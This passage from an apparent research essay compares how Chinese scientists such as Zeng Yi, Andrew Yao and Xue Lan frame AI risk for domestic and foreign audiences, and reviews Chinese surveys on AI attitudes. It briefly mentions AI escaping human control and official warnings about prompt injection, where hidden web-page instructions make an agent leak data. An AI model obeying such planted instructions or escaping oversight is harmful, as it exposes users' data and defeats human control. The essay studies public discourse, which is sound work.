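| Zeng, UN Security Council, July 2023 | Extinction | Present in the short and long term | Working group; human control of weapons | – | – |
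| Yao, Yicai, July 2025 | AI may be hard to control | AGI sooner than expected | Stronger governance, no specific rule | No | Yes |
| Shanghai Consensus, July 2025 | AI may escape control | "May" | Safety assurances, red lines, research | – | – |
| Xue, *People's Daily*, July 2026 | Loss of control is the most concerning risk | Has begun to appear | Faster rules; avoid self-improvement without engineers | – | Yes |
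| Xue, Capitol Hill, April 2026 | A world where a few hold all the best tools | Uncertain | Agile rules; joint safety standards | Yes | Yes |
| London statement, Chinese web page, May 2026 | Large-scale harm, in the headline | Within a year for cyberattacks | Delayed releases and access controls in a full text | No | Yes, briefly |
| London statement, English web page, June 2026 | Societal-scale harm, in the text | Within a year for cyberattacks | General priorities and a link | No | No |

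None of the pairs meets every condition. Yao's compares one man's message with a group's, and the London pair consists of two web pages from different institutes. Still, the danger sounds graver abroad in two pairs, and graver or more prominent at home in the other two. Four chosen pairs can't show the size of the average gap, but they do refute the claim that these scientists are always milder at home.

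### Zeng and Yao

Zeng's interview in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* and his briefing to the Security Council were 67 days apart. In both he argued that AI doesn't really understand anything and shouldn't make decisions in place of people. He raised extinction only at the Council, but he called for stronger action in the interview, where he defended the six-month pause. When he mentioned AI's benefits in the interview, it was partly to complain that developers mainly applied AI to education and health, where the financial return was clearer, and that it contributed next to nothing (微乎其微) to biodiversity, climate or fairness.

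Those 67 days include 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction, which Zeng signed. He may have spoken differently in July because the subject had become more familiar rather than because diplomats were listening.

Three years later, Chinese readers got much the same warning as the Council. On 4 July 2026, the mainland news site Guancha reported on Zeng's remarks at the World Peace Forum in Beijing under the headline *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* ("Zeng Yi: The risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed"). The forum is international, so his audience wasn't purely domestic, but Guancha was writing for readers of Chinese. In mid-September, CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quoted a paper in which Zeng wrote that "the hidden danger of human extinction" was "growing by the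 day". The American version makes the danger sound more urgent, but both articles report a warning of human extinction.

His remedies in 2026 differ more. In January, *People's Daily* asked him about the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. He explained why people had signed it and suggested a slightly slower pace. Less than four months later, he told Senator Bernie Sanders that he, Xue and the physicist Max Tegmark had all joined a superintelligence statement, apparently the same one, and summed up its message as "we should stop superintelligence", according to Pekingnology's transcript of the Capitol Hill panel, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He also told Sanders "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI". *People's Daily* may have cut a blunter answer, but going by what was printed, he asked for much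 less in *People's Daily* than on the panel, and this is the clearest gap in the whole comparison.

The comparison is weakest for Yao. Days after he signed the Shanghai Consensus, he told Yicai that "several experts" thought AI might become hard to control, whereas the signatories gave a similar warning in their own name. The interview appears in Yicai's English edition, and the scientists met in Shanghai, so "home" and "abroad" describe the intended audiences at best.

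Comparing Yao's own statements to foreign and Chinese audiences makes more sense. He was mild in both the 2023 IDAIS press release for foreign journalists and his 2026 speech to new students at Tsinghua. His sharper comments, on deception and "existential risks", reached foreigners through a Hong Kong newspaper, and it is hard to tell how widely mainland readers saw them.

### Xue and the London statement

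Xue, by contrast, gave the stronger warning at home. In July he told a mainland newspaper that loss of control was the most concerning risk, and he brought up a pause himself. He did neither on Capitol Hill in April. He had a good opportunity to frighten American lawmakers there, but he discussed institutions, standards and unequal access to AI instead.

The time between Xue's two appearances again complicates the comparison, because Xi Jinping spoke about preventing loss of control at the Shanghai AI conference on 17 July, between the two. The speech may have made it easier for Xue to raise the subject in a Party newspaper two weeks later. It can't be the whole explanation, because Xue had co-signed a similar warning in *Science* in 2024, and Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management had put it online in Chinese.

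Even Xue's April remarks exist in two versions. In the text published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, he calls AI a change that people must "learn how to embrace". Pekingnology's version has "learn how to cope with". It also includes two passages missing from the institute's text, one in which he tells Sanders that "China recognizes the AI risks" and a whole answer about children and online safety in which he says that governance always has to play catch-up. Both versions are in English, so translation isn't the cause. Someone at the institute may have edited the record, or the institute may have published Xue's prepared notes and he departed from them when he spoke. If he did, he sounded slightly more worried in front of the Americans than in his notes. In any case, a single verb is too little evidence to measure a gap between his messages at home and abroad.

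The London statement of April 2026, which Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed, allows a cleaner comparison of Chinese and English messages because the content should be identical. Tsinghua AIR's Chinese report had a headline about preventing large-scale harm to society and included the full statement in both languages. A week later, the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which Yao heads, published an English report. Its headline mentioned only that experts had signed a declaration, and readers had to follow a link for the full text. Both reports mentioned that people could lose control of increasingly autonomous systems. Visitors to the Chinese page saw more of the warning, though this may be due to how the two press offices work.

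The official Chinese translation of the statement also changes its force in several places:

| English text | Chinese text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Some frontier AI systems" can carry out attacks | "Frontier AI systems" can | Stronger |
| Some damage is "now likely" | Some damage is "now hard to avoid" (难以避免) | Stronger |
| Millions of lives at stake | Tens of millions | Stronger |
| Trillions of dollars at stake | Hundreds of billions | Weaker |
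| Cyberattacks are "already upon us" | They are "close at hand" (近在眼前) | Weaker |
| Significant damage is "likely" within a year | It "may" happen (可能) | Weaker |

These are the changes that stand out on a close reading, not a full count. The translator who multiplied the deaths by ten was probably not trying to calm Chinese readers. An odder slip appears in Tsinghua AIR's own summary, which describes the chance that weak groups will soon gain state-level hacking abilities with 有望 (*youwang*), a word Chinese writers normally use for things they hope will happen.

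### Chinese coverage of the Capitol Hill panel

There seems to be no known report of the panel by a mainland newspaper or broadcaster. Xue's Institute for AI International Governance covered it in English, in stronger terms than he used in his own answers. The institute reported that the four speakers thought current assessments might underestimate the risks, and that they compared AI governance to Cold War nuclear arms control. It also said Xue proposed "shared risk monitoring systems", which is more detailed than his remarks in Pekingnology's transcript.

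In Hong Kong, China Review News published an editorial on the subject on 6 May, *社評：人工智能安全亟待列入中美峰會議程* ("AI safety urgently needs a place on the China–US summit agenda"). It opens with Sanders's invitation to "two Chinese scholars", then accuses the *Washington Post*, which had called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy, of hostility to China and zero-sum thinking. The editorial mentions existential risk (生存风险) and a 10 per cent chance that runaway AI destroys humanity, but in these passages they are presented as Sanders's worries. It argues that because the two powers can hardly cooperate on core technology, they need to coordinate to prevent misjudgements.

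Another Hong Kong commentator wrote about the panel in an English-language article, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026). He found the discussion sound but its contents "accessibly nondescript". He used it to propose shared efforts against malicious groups, more open academic exchange, and a joint committee to keep a list of warning signs in AI models. Like the editorial, his article treats the panel chiefly as an argument for diplomacy.

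Mainland editors cover American calls to stop AI. On 15 September, the news portal Ifeng carried a Guancha report, *美国左右翼罕见同台*, about Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon appearing at the same conference in Washington. It describes Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to halt work on more advanced systems until a new regulator has rules in place. Guancha presented this as an example of strange alliances in American politics, and no Chinese scientist is accountable for the report.

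The subject alone therefore probably did not keep the April panel out of the mainland press. Editors may have thought an evening event with no Chinese official present was minor. They may also have preferred not to show two government advisers discussing human extinction with an American politician two weeks before Donald Trump visited Beijing. Either way, most mainland readers probably never heard that Zeng had told Americans to stop superintelligence.

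### What could explain the differences

If scientists are being careful about the authorities, they can be expected to hold back at home from saying things officials dislike, such as criticising Chinese policy or asking for slower Chinese development. They should find it easier to discuss a danger that Xi himself has mentioned. Zeng's 2026 remedies fit this pattern well. So does Xue's treatment of China's record, since he admitted to "weaknesses and problems" in Washington but told *People's Daily* that no other country was as proactive. Zeng's defence of the pause in 2023 fits poorly, though officials had taken less of a position then. By September 2026, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News, the government saw calls to slow down as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

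Speakers also choose different subjects to suit their audiences, without contradicting themselves. A diplomat wants to hear about nuclear weapons, and a parent in Shanghai wants to know what a child should study. This can account for Zeng's statements in 2023 and most of the difference between Xue's two, since Xue was answering Sanders's question about institutions. But almost any difference can be explained this way, so the best check is a question that comes up in both places. Zeng faced one in 2026, when both *People's Daily* and Sanders's panel discussed the campaign against superintelligence. He was firmer in Washington, so caution probably played some part.

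Group statements can also differ from what their signatories say alone. If the strong wording comes from the group, signatories should use milder language when they speak for themselves, whether in Beijing or in London. Yao fits this pattern best, and Xue fits it too. A signatory's emphasis can also differ greatly from the text's, as Zeng's did on Capitol Hill. He had signed the 2024 Beijing statement, which suggested "mathematical proofs" as one way for developers to show that their systems are safe. He told Sanders's audience that provably 100 per cent safe AI may be impossible, citing the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. (Their results rule out a single method that could check every program, but not a proof about one particular program, so the obstacle is smaller than he implied.) The two positions are compatible because the statement also allowed for quantitative guarantees, but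 readers could not have inferred Zeng's doubts from his signature. He also spoke of extinction when he briefed the Security Council on his own, which group wording can't explain.

If foreign journalists and politicians choose the most striking words, the gap between messages at home and abroad should shrink when people read the full transcript. For example, Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy site, reported Xue's complaint at the Capitol Hill panel that the world had been "not very effective" against AI's threats, which the site described as "including both existential risks and the possibility of rapid job loss". In the transcript, Xue's answer mentions neither existential risks nor job loss.

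Sanders was selective too. When he asked whether Yao was exaggerating about "existential risks", he quoted only those two words, and Yao was not there to explain them. He also read out Zeng's sentence about a superintelligence that sees humans as ants, which on its own would make Zeng seem gloomier to Americans than he is. Zeng replied that he used it to make a more hopeful point than his fellow panellist David Krueger had. He said that if people become kinder to other species, they have a chance of teaching AI to be "super altruistic".

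Mistranslation should strengthen some warnings and weaken others, without consistently calming one audience. The London statement fits this pattern, as does the first IDAIS statement, in which AI "may" pose an existential risk in the English version and "will" in the Chinese. But translators did not add the mention of extinction to Zeng's briefing or remove loss of control from Xue's answers. Translation affects small differences in tone much more than whether a danger is mentioned at all.

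### Are the warnings made for foreigners?

Some Americans doubt that the warnings are sincere. Before the panel, Fox News accused Sanders of "cozying up" to Chinese officials while backing policies that critics said would weaken America against Beijing. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) went further, suggesting that Beijing was working through Sanders. On this theory, Chinese experts frighten Americans into slowing down while Chinese laboratories catch up.

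*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives the best reply to the claim that these warnings are propaganda aimed at foreigners. It points out that most of its sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many are speeches given in China to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English or in foreign media. A campaign aimed at foreigners would be poorly designed if it mainly worried the Chinese public. The essay adds that, for ordinary Chinese people who follow AI, these scientists are among the most prominent and authoritative voices on how the technology will affect society.

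This is a good argument, but it covers fewer people than it seems to. The essay is about Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, and its author chose them partly because Western media had paid them less attention, so their warnings were less likely to have had foreign promotion. Yao, Zeng and Xue have all spoken at international events and signed statements in English, so the argument needs separate evidence for each of them. For Xue, there is the *People's Daily* interview, and for Zeng, there are his 2023 interview and his January talk with the same paper. The evidence for Yao is weaker, because his speech to students is domestic but contains only a few sentences on control.

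Well-known professors must now also expect foreigners to read their speeches, even those given in Chinese. Many of these speeches appear in translation within days, and Xue himself revised the English version of his 2026 Tsinghua lecture.

Some material written for foreign readers also appears in Chinese. Xiao Qian (肖茜), deputy dean of Xue's governance institute, argued in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* that China and the United States should keep talking about the risks of frontier models. In September 2026 Tsinghua CISS posted the article in Chinese with the English original underneath. The centre doesn't seem to want to keep its foreign message from Chinese readers, though its website reaches mostly specialists.

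A scientist can sincerely fear AI even if his government has him speak abroad because his fear is useful to it. Chinese-language warnings are strong evidence that the fear isn't an act for foreigners, but much weaker evidence about why officials allow or encourage particular people to express it abroad.

### Why collections of quotations can't settle it

In 2024, Wasil and Durgin assembled a larger collection of statements than the four pairs, but they picked statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They searched first for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能), then for other terms they came across, including 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They gave priority to senior academics and officials, and did not set out to describe debates over how likely or plausible the risks are.

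A search for "existential risk" finds the interviews in which people mention it but misses those in which the same people discuss only other subjects, such as hospitals. Without the missed interviews, nobody can work out how often these people raise existential risk. Suppose a scientist gives 100 interviews at home and ten abroad, and mentions extinction in five of each. A collection built from such a search would contain five quotations from each place and suggest that he says the same thing everywhere, even though he raised extinction in 5 per cent of his interviews at home and 50 per cent abroad.

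The choice of sources adds a second layer of selection. Wasil and Durgin used an existing English translation whenever they found one, and took the remarks of Zeng, Zhang Yaqin, Zhang Bo and the security researcher Fang Binxing from a single website on Chinese views of AI safety. Somebody had therefore already judged those passages worth translating for foreigners. For the American side, they favoured statements to government bodies, such as testimony to Congress, so the comparison may set a Chinese magazine article against what a company head told senators.

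The paper's purpose was to illustrate what experts in each country say, so none of this is a fault in it. Its authors call their method subjective and don't claim to compare what experts say at home with what they say abroad. The collection does show that some stark warnings appeared in China. In the magazine *Internet Weekly*, for example, Zhang Yaqin compared AI to nuclear technology in 2023 and said that, given the choice, "perhaps it would be best not to discover dangerous materials like uranium". This is at least as gloomy as the extinction statement he signed that year.

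To measure a gap, researchers would have to collect everything a few scientists said in public over a fixed period, in both Chinese and English, including interviews where AI risk never came up. Two people would then code each statement separately, without knowing its source. The researchers would also need full recordings where possible, because a Chinese editor can cut a warning and an American reporter can quote only the warning.

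## How Chinese audiences receive the warnings

View counts show that warnings about AI circulate in China, but people who see a warning may not believe it, and those who believe it may not want AI development to slow down. Surveys show that most people in China like AI but also see risks in it. No published study seems to show whether Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi or Xue Lan has changed anyone's mind.

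### Western essays in Chinese media

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers on 18 May 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on exposure. Its author, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), collected 61 mainland Chinese sources about four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within the next few years.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources | Likely readership |
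|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo and others | A scenario in which the US and China race to superintelligence | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
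| "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more than that. On Zhihu, a popular question-and-answer site, threads about "AI 2027" drew nearly 200,000 views, and threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000. These figures are good for long essays about future technology but small for China, where a million readers would be about one in a thousand WeChat users.

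The author classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. AI Frontiers describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", and some of the coverage was warm. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he campaigns for American restrictions on selling chips to China. But careful summaries of an argument don't show that the writers or their readers accepted it. The study's most vivid sign of belief comes from one Zhihu user, who compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car discussing where to eat while the front has already gone over a cliff.

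Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, though it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 per cent among sources on "AI 2027" and 18 per cent among those on Amodei's essay. Most mentions were brief. The financial news site Wallstreetcn published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". AI Era shortened the timeline in "AI 2027" and left out everything about China.

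According to AI Frontiers, individual writers and editors probably made these cuts without instructions from the state, since the original essays are freely accessible in China and some sources did discuss the passages about China. Readers may also care more about new technology than about geopolitics. The cuts probably made the warnings easier to accept. Readers still learned that people might lose control of AI, but often didn't learn that the original essays described the Chinese government as part of the danger.

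The study measures interest in the subject, not how people respond to Chinese scientists. Its closest evidence on that response is a remark about a Chinese commentary on the April panel where Xue and Zeng spoke to Senator Bernie Sanders. Several sites carried the commentary, so some mainland readers may have heard of the panel. But the commentary stressed Sanders's fears and his treaty proposal, and the study gives no view count for it.

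The neutral tone may not have lasted either. The author finished the count before September 2026, when Chinese state newspapers accused Amodei and other American executives of using safety to protect their lead. A similar count of articles about Amodei's September essay could produce quite different results.

State-affiliated bodies paid little attention to the four essays. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-backed news site, covered two of them, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Technology accounts and financial outlets published most of the other coverage, so its readers were probably better informed about AI than most people. AI Frontiers argues that this small audience could matter a great deal, because it may include engineers at leading Chinese laboratories and people who advise regulators. This is plausible, since Chinese academics and journalists bring foreign debates into rulemaking,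 but view counts don't show who the viewers were.

### The "lobster" manual

Practical warnings seem to spread more easily. In early 2026 large numbers of Chinese users installed OpenClaw, the AI agent whose faulty add-ons Xue discussed at the China Development Forum. Users nicknamed it the "lobster". AI Safety in China describes three official warnings:

- On 5 February, the industry ministry's vulnerability database reported "relatively high security risks" in some versions.
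- In mid-March, CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned about malicious plug-ins, known vulnerabilities and agents that misunderstand what their users want. It also described prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to make the agent leak data.
- A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

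On RedNote (小红书), a social network better known for shopping and travel tips, the phrase "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views, roughly as many as AI Frontiers estimates for all the Chinese coverage of Amodei's essay. WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

The manual had several advantages over a professor's interview: it came from a powerful ministry, had a funny name, and was about software that people had on their own computers. The figures can't show which mattered most. The RedNote count may also include people who were only sharing the joke. Forwarding is a better sign of interest than viewing because it takes some effort, but neither figure shows that anyone changed their settings or removed the software.

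The official response is better documented. CNCERT later published separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, and the standards committee TC260 drafted a guide covering OpenClaw from installation to removal.

Most of these dangers are present harms or misuse. Someone who forwards a warning about leaked passwords hasn't accepted that people could lose control of a superintelligence. One item on CNCERT's list, an agent that misreads its user's wishes, is closer to loss of control (*shikong*). It is a small, correctable version of Zeng's example of an AI that follows a badly written order. Scientists might start with this item when they explain loss of control to the public.

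### What the surveys found

Surveys come closer to measuring belief, although their questions are generally about AI as a whole and not about any scientist's warning. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the 2025 Chinese figures from a yearly international survey by the polling company Ipsos, and also covers a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) reports a poll by the public relations firm Edelman.

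Three other surveys covered only China. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, ran a national household survey, and *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) analyses the survey's questions on AI. The Jamestown Foundation published a survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking University. The news site The Paper ran a poll that Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) describe in *The State of AI Safety in China*, a report for Concordia AI.

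| Survey | Date | Sample and method | Subject | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Paper | March 2024 | Unrepresentative; over two-thirds under 35 | AI's continued development might lead to loss of control | 63% agree |
| Students | April 2024 | 510 at Tsinghua, 518 at Peking University | AI will do more good than harm | About 80% agree |
| CASS | October 2024 to February 2025 | 10,294 valid face-to-face interviews in 31 provinces | Benefits and risks of AI, each rated from 1 to 7 | Benefits 4.97, risks 4.50 |
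| Ipsos | March to April 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries, online | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% agree |
| Melbourne and KPMG | 2025 | 48,340 people in 47 countries, online | Regular use of AI at work | Over 80% of employees |
| Edelman | Released November 2025 | China, Brazil, Germany, Britain and the US | Trust in AI | 87% |
| Ipsos | 2026 | Yearly international survey | Excitement about AI | 83% |

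Pew Research Center's surveys provide little evidence of how Chinese audiences receive the warnings. It questioned 45,658 people in 37 countries between February and May 2026, but did not include mainland China. An earlier Pew survey found that a median of 27 per cent across 25 countries trusted China to regulate AI effectively, but that finding concerns foreign views of China.

The international polls all show that Chinese respondents are unusually positive about AI. In Ipsos's 2025 poll, fewer than half of them agreed with the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", compared with 52 per cent of respondents worldwide, and China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement. Some 78 per cent in China expected AI to save them time, against 56 per cent worldwide. More than 85 per cent thought that AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while Asterisk's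 *China's Last Bus* puts the American figure below 45 per cent.

People can be enthusiastic about AI without relying on it blindly. In 2026, Ipsos found that 79 per cent of Chinese respondents do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets it compared. Edelman's figure of 87 per cent who trust AI does not capture this caution, but the two findings are compatible. If both figures held for the same group, at least 66 per cent of its members would trust AI in general and still doubt some of its answers.

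### The risks people were asked about

The CASS survey has by far the best sample for judging national opinion. Interviewers visited homes in 314 urban and rural communities and questioned adults aged 18 to 70. Their answers were more moderate than the online polls suggest. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, respondents scored the benefits of AI only about half a point higher than the risks. They were most willing to accept household robots (5.66) and least willing to accept virtual companions (3.96).

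But the eight questions about risk covered subjects such as lost jobs, privacy, biased algorithms and ethics. The survey therefore shows that many Chinese adults worry about present harms, but it did not measure whether they fear an AI system that nobody can switch off.

The polls that did ask about such dangers have much weaker samples. In The Paper's poll, 63 per cent agreed that AI "might" lead to loss of control. This is weaker support for the scientists than it sounds. Zhou, Ng and Tse point out that it was unclear what "loss of control" meant, so respondents could have been thinking of anything from a faulty self-driving car to a machine takeover. They also weren't asked to weigh this danger against the benefits. In 2024 Zhou, Ng and Tse concluded cautiously that the Chinese public seemed to think advanced AI could cause extinction, but also that people could control the risk.

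In the student survey, existential risk ranked third among students' worries about AI, after surveillance and misinformation, but AI ranked last among possible causes of human extinction. These answers are compatible, because a student can think that extinction would be among the worst things AI could do and still consider nuclear war or a pandemic more likely to cause it. These students had unusually good access to the debate, since Yao, Zhang and Xue all work at Tsinghua. If the warnings had convinced many people by the spring of 2024, these two campuses would have been likely places to find them.

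Surprisingly, people in the CASS data who saw more risk in AI were slightly *more* willing to accept it. The correlation was 0.11, so perceived risk accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in acceptance. Perceived benefits correlated much more strongly with acceptance, at 0.49.

Knowledge explains part of the pattern, because people who understood AI better tended to see more benefits and more risks. But the link between perceived risk and acceptance remained after the researchers controlled for knowledge. They suggest that people can trust a technology while staying alert to its dangers, which they call "vigilant trust". They also suggest that people who believe the government will protect them may feel free to take more risks. Another possibility is that some respondents give high scores to whatever an interviewer reads out, which would produce a small positive link by itself.

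The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show what happens when someone's fear increases. Still, it gives scientists who warn about AI a reason not to assume that readers they convince of the risks will want less of it.

### How far to trust the answers

Online surveys miss people who are rarely online, and they tend to overrepresent young, urban and educated people. Stanford HAI raises this concern about the Melbourne survey, using Nigeria as its main example. In China, factory workers, older villagers and people who avoid new technology are probably the hardest to reach, and they may have less reason to like AI.

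This bias probably does not explain the whole gap with the United States. Suppose, for illustration, that 87 per cent of connected city-dwellers trust AI, that 60 per cent of everyone else does, and that the two groups are the same size. The national figure would then be about 74 per cent, still more than twice the 32 per cent Edelman reports for the United States. The Melbourne researchers also report that differences between countries remained after they allowed for age and education.

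The CASS interviewers reached many people whom an online panel would miss, but the researchers dropped some of them from the published analysis by excluding anyone who answered "do not know" to key questions, such as whether a particular use of AI was acceptable. This cut the sample by more than a third, from 10,294 to 6,617. Nearly 90 per cent of those who remained had finished high school, far above the national level. The averages therefore describe people with an opinion about AI rather than all Chinese adults.

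Politics may influence the answers too. The government treats AI as a national project, and some respondents may feel they are expected to be enthusiastic, especially when someone from a state academy interviews them at home. The effect is probably small for a question about household robots, but it could be much larger when respondents are asked whether the Chinese government should regulate AI, because that question is partly about the government.

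The students named surveillance as their greatest worry, which is some reassurance on this point, because people afraid to answer candidly would probably have chosen something safer. But the students could have been thinking of surveillance by companies or foreign governments, and students at elite universities may feel freer to speak than other people.

Even a sincere answer that someone is excited about AI is poor evidence that they have heard the warnings and rejected them. Asterisk argues that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a country that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A clerk who fears losing her job to AI has good reason to learn it quickly, and may tell a pollster she is excited. The founders who came to this year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference afraid of moving too slowly may have felt something similar.

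### What people want done

The surveys show strong support for regulation. In the student survey, 85.3 per cent agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, while 6.03 per cent disagreed. (One summary by the Jamestown Foundation gives 31 per cent, but only the higher figure adds up with those who disagreed or had no clear view.)

The result is less distinctively Chinese than it looks. The Jamestown Foundation compares it with an American poll from November 2022, in which 82 per cent of adults supported regulation. In another American poll two months later, only 55 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI. The two American results differ from each other far more than the first differs from the Chinese students' result, so the wording of the question seems to matter at least as much as the country.

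In Zeng's 2023 survey in China, far more respondents supported compulsory rules than a six-month pause. People readily approve of rules when the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. A pause has obvious drawbacks, since new products would arrive later and competitors might catch up.

Most of the students (60.7 per cent) also thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States worked together, while about a quarter thought it would be safe either way. The majority view is close to what Fu Ying and Xue have argued. But both scholars and students could have got the idea from official policy, which has long favoured cooperation, so the agreement doesn't show that the scholars persuaded the students.

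Public support for regulation in China does not show that the scientists' warnings have influenced opinion. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion surveys, finds that people generally favour careful management of AI, including in countries where few have heard of Yao or Xue. To credit the scientists, researchers would have to show that people who came across their warnings support regulation more than similar people who did not.

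### Testing whether the scientists persuade anyone

There is very little direct evidence of how Chinese audiences receive these warnings. Dong recalls that scientists and policymakers "nodded gravely" when Geoffrey Hinton spoke in Shanghai in 2025, but they were an expert audience listening to a foreigner.

Comments under the scientists' Chinese interviews could give a more natural picture of the range of ordinary readers' reactions, but they would not show how common each reaction is across the country. Only people with strong views tend to comment, and on WeChat the account that publishes an article can choose which comments other readers see.

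Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher randomly assigns who sees a warning. The most relevant one dates from April 2026. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang Meijuan, 2026) describes an online experiment with 635 Chinese adults. Each participant had to look for 40 seconds at an invented post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. The post gave one of six sources: scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Each source was paired with either a "visible" or an "invisible" risk, making 12 versions. Participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post. The researchers also measured how credible participants found the information and how much they feared AI.

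This experiment comes close to testing whether a scientist's warning counts for more than an official's. The data are public, but the results do not seem to have been published yet. With about 53 people for each version, or 106 for each source, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between two sources of at least roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. The posts also refer to scientists as a group, not to Yao or Zeng, and the listed measures don't include what participants wanted governments or companies to do.

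Earlier experiments suggest that small changes in a warning can matter. *The Information Framing Effect of "AI Unemployment"* (2024), a Chinese preprint, compares two ways of presenting figures about jobs lost to AI. People who saw the figures as probabilities were more willing to recommend jobs that involve a lot of work with AI. If this also applies to other risks, "a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe" may affect readers differently from the same estimate in another form. But unemployment is a familiar danger, and people may react differently to extinction.

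A better test of the scientists' influence would use their real words. The Shanghai Consensus of July 2025 is useful for this because Yao, Hinton and Fu all signed its warning that AI may escape human control. Researchers could therefore attribute the same sentence to a Chinese scientist, a foreign scientist or a former Chinese official without deceiving anyone. The experiment could work as follows:

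1. Recruit about 2,400 adults through household visits, and ask what they have already heard about the dangers of AI and from whom.
2. Give each person one of six short articles at random. One would describe AI without any warning. Three would carry the warning under the name of Yao, Hinton or Fu. A fifth would add a specific remedy to Yao's warning, and a sixth would add Gong Ke's reply that not developing is the greatest danger.
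3. Ask how likely people think a loss of control is, and how soon it might happen.
4. Ask what they want done, with the costs included. For example, would they accept waiting a year for better medical AI so that inspectors could test it first?
5. Repeat the questions a month later to see whether any effect has lasted.

With 400 people in each group, researchers could detect differences about half as large as those in Zhang Meijuan's experiment. For politically awkward questions, they could use a method that hides individual answers. Half of the respondents would see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half would do the same with a fifth statement added, such as "Chinese companies should slow down". If the second group's average were 0.3 higher, that would mean about 30 per cent of people agree with the added statement.

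Researchers could also compare opinion before and after a prominent interview, but the interview's effect would be hard to isolate. Xi Jinping spoke about preventing loss of control two weeks before Xue's July interview, so a change in opinion in August could have come from either man's remarks, or from news of the break-in at Hugging Face.

A persuasive warning has little effect on national opinion if few people read it. If an article reached one adult in a thousand and changed the minds of one reader in ten, it would change the views of only one adult in 10,000. It could still matter if some of the people it persuaded helped to write the rules on AI.
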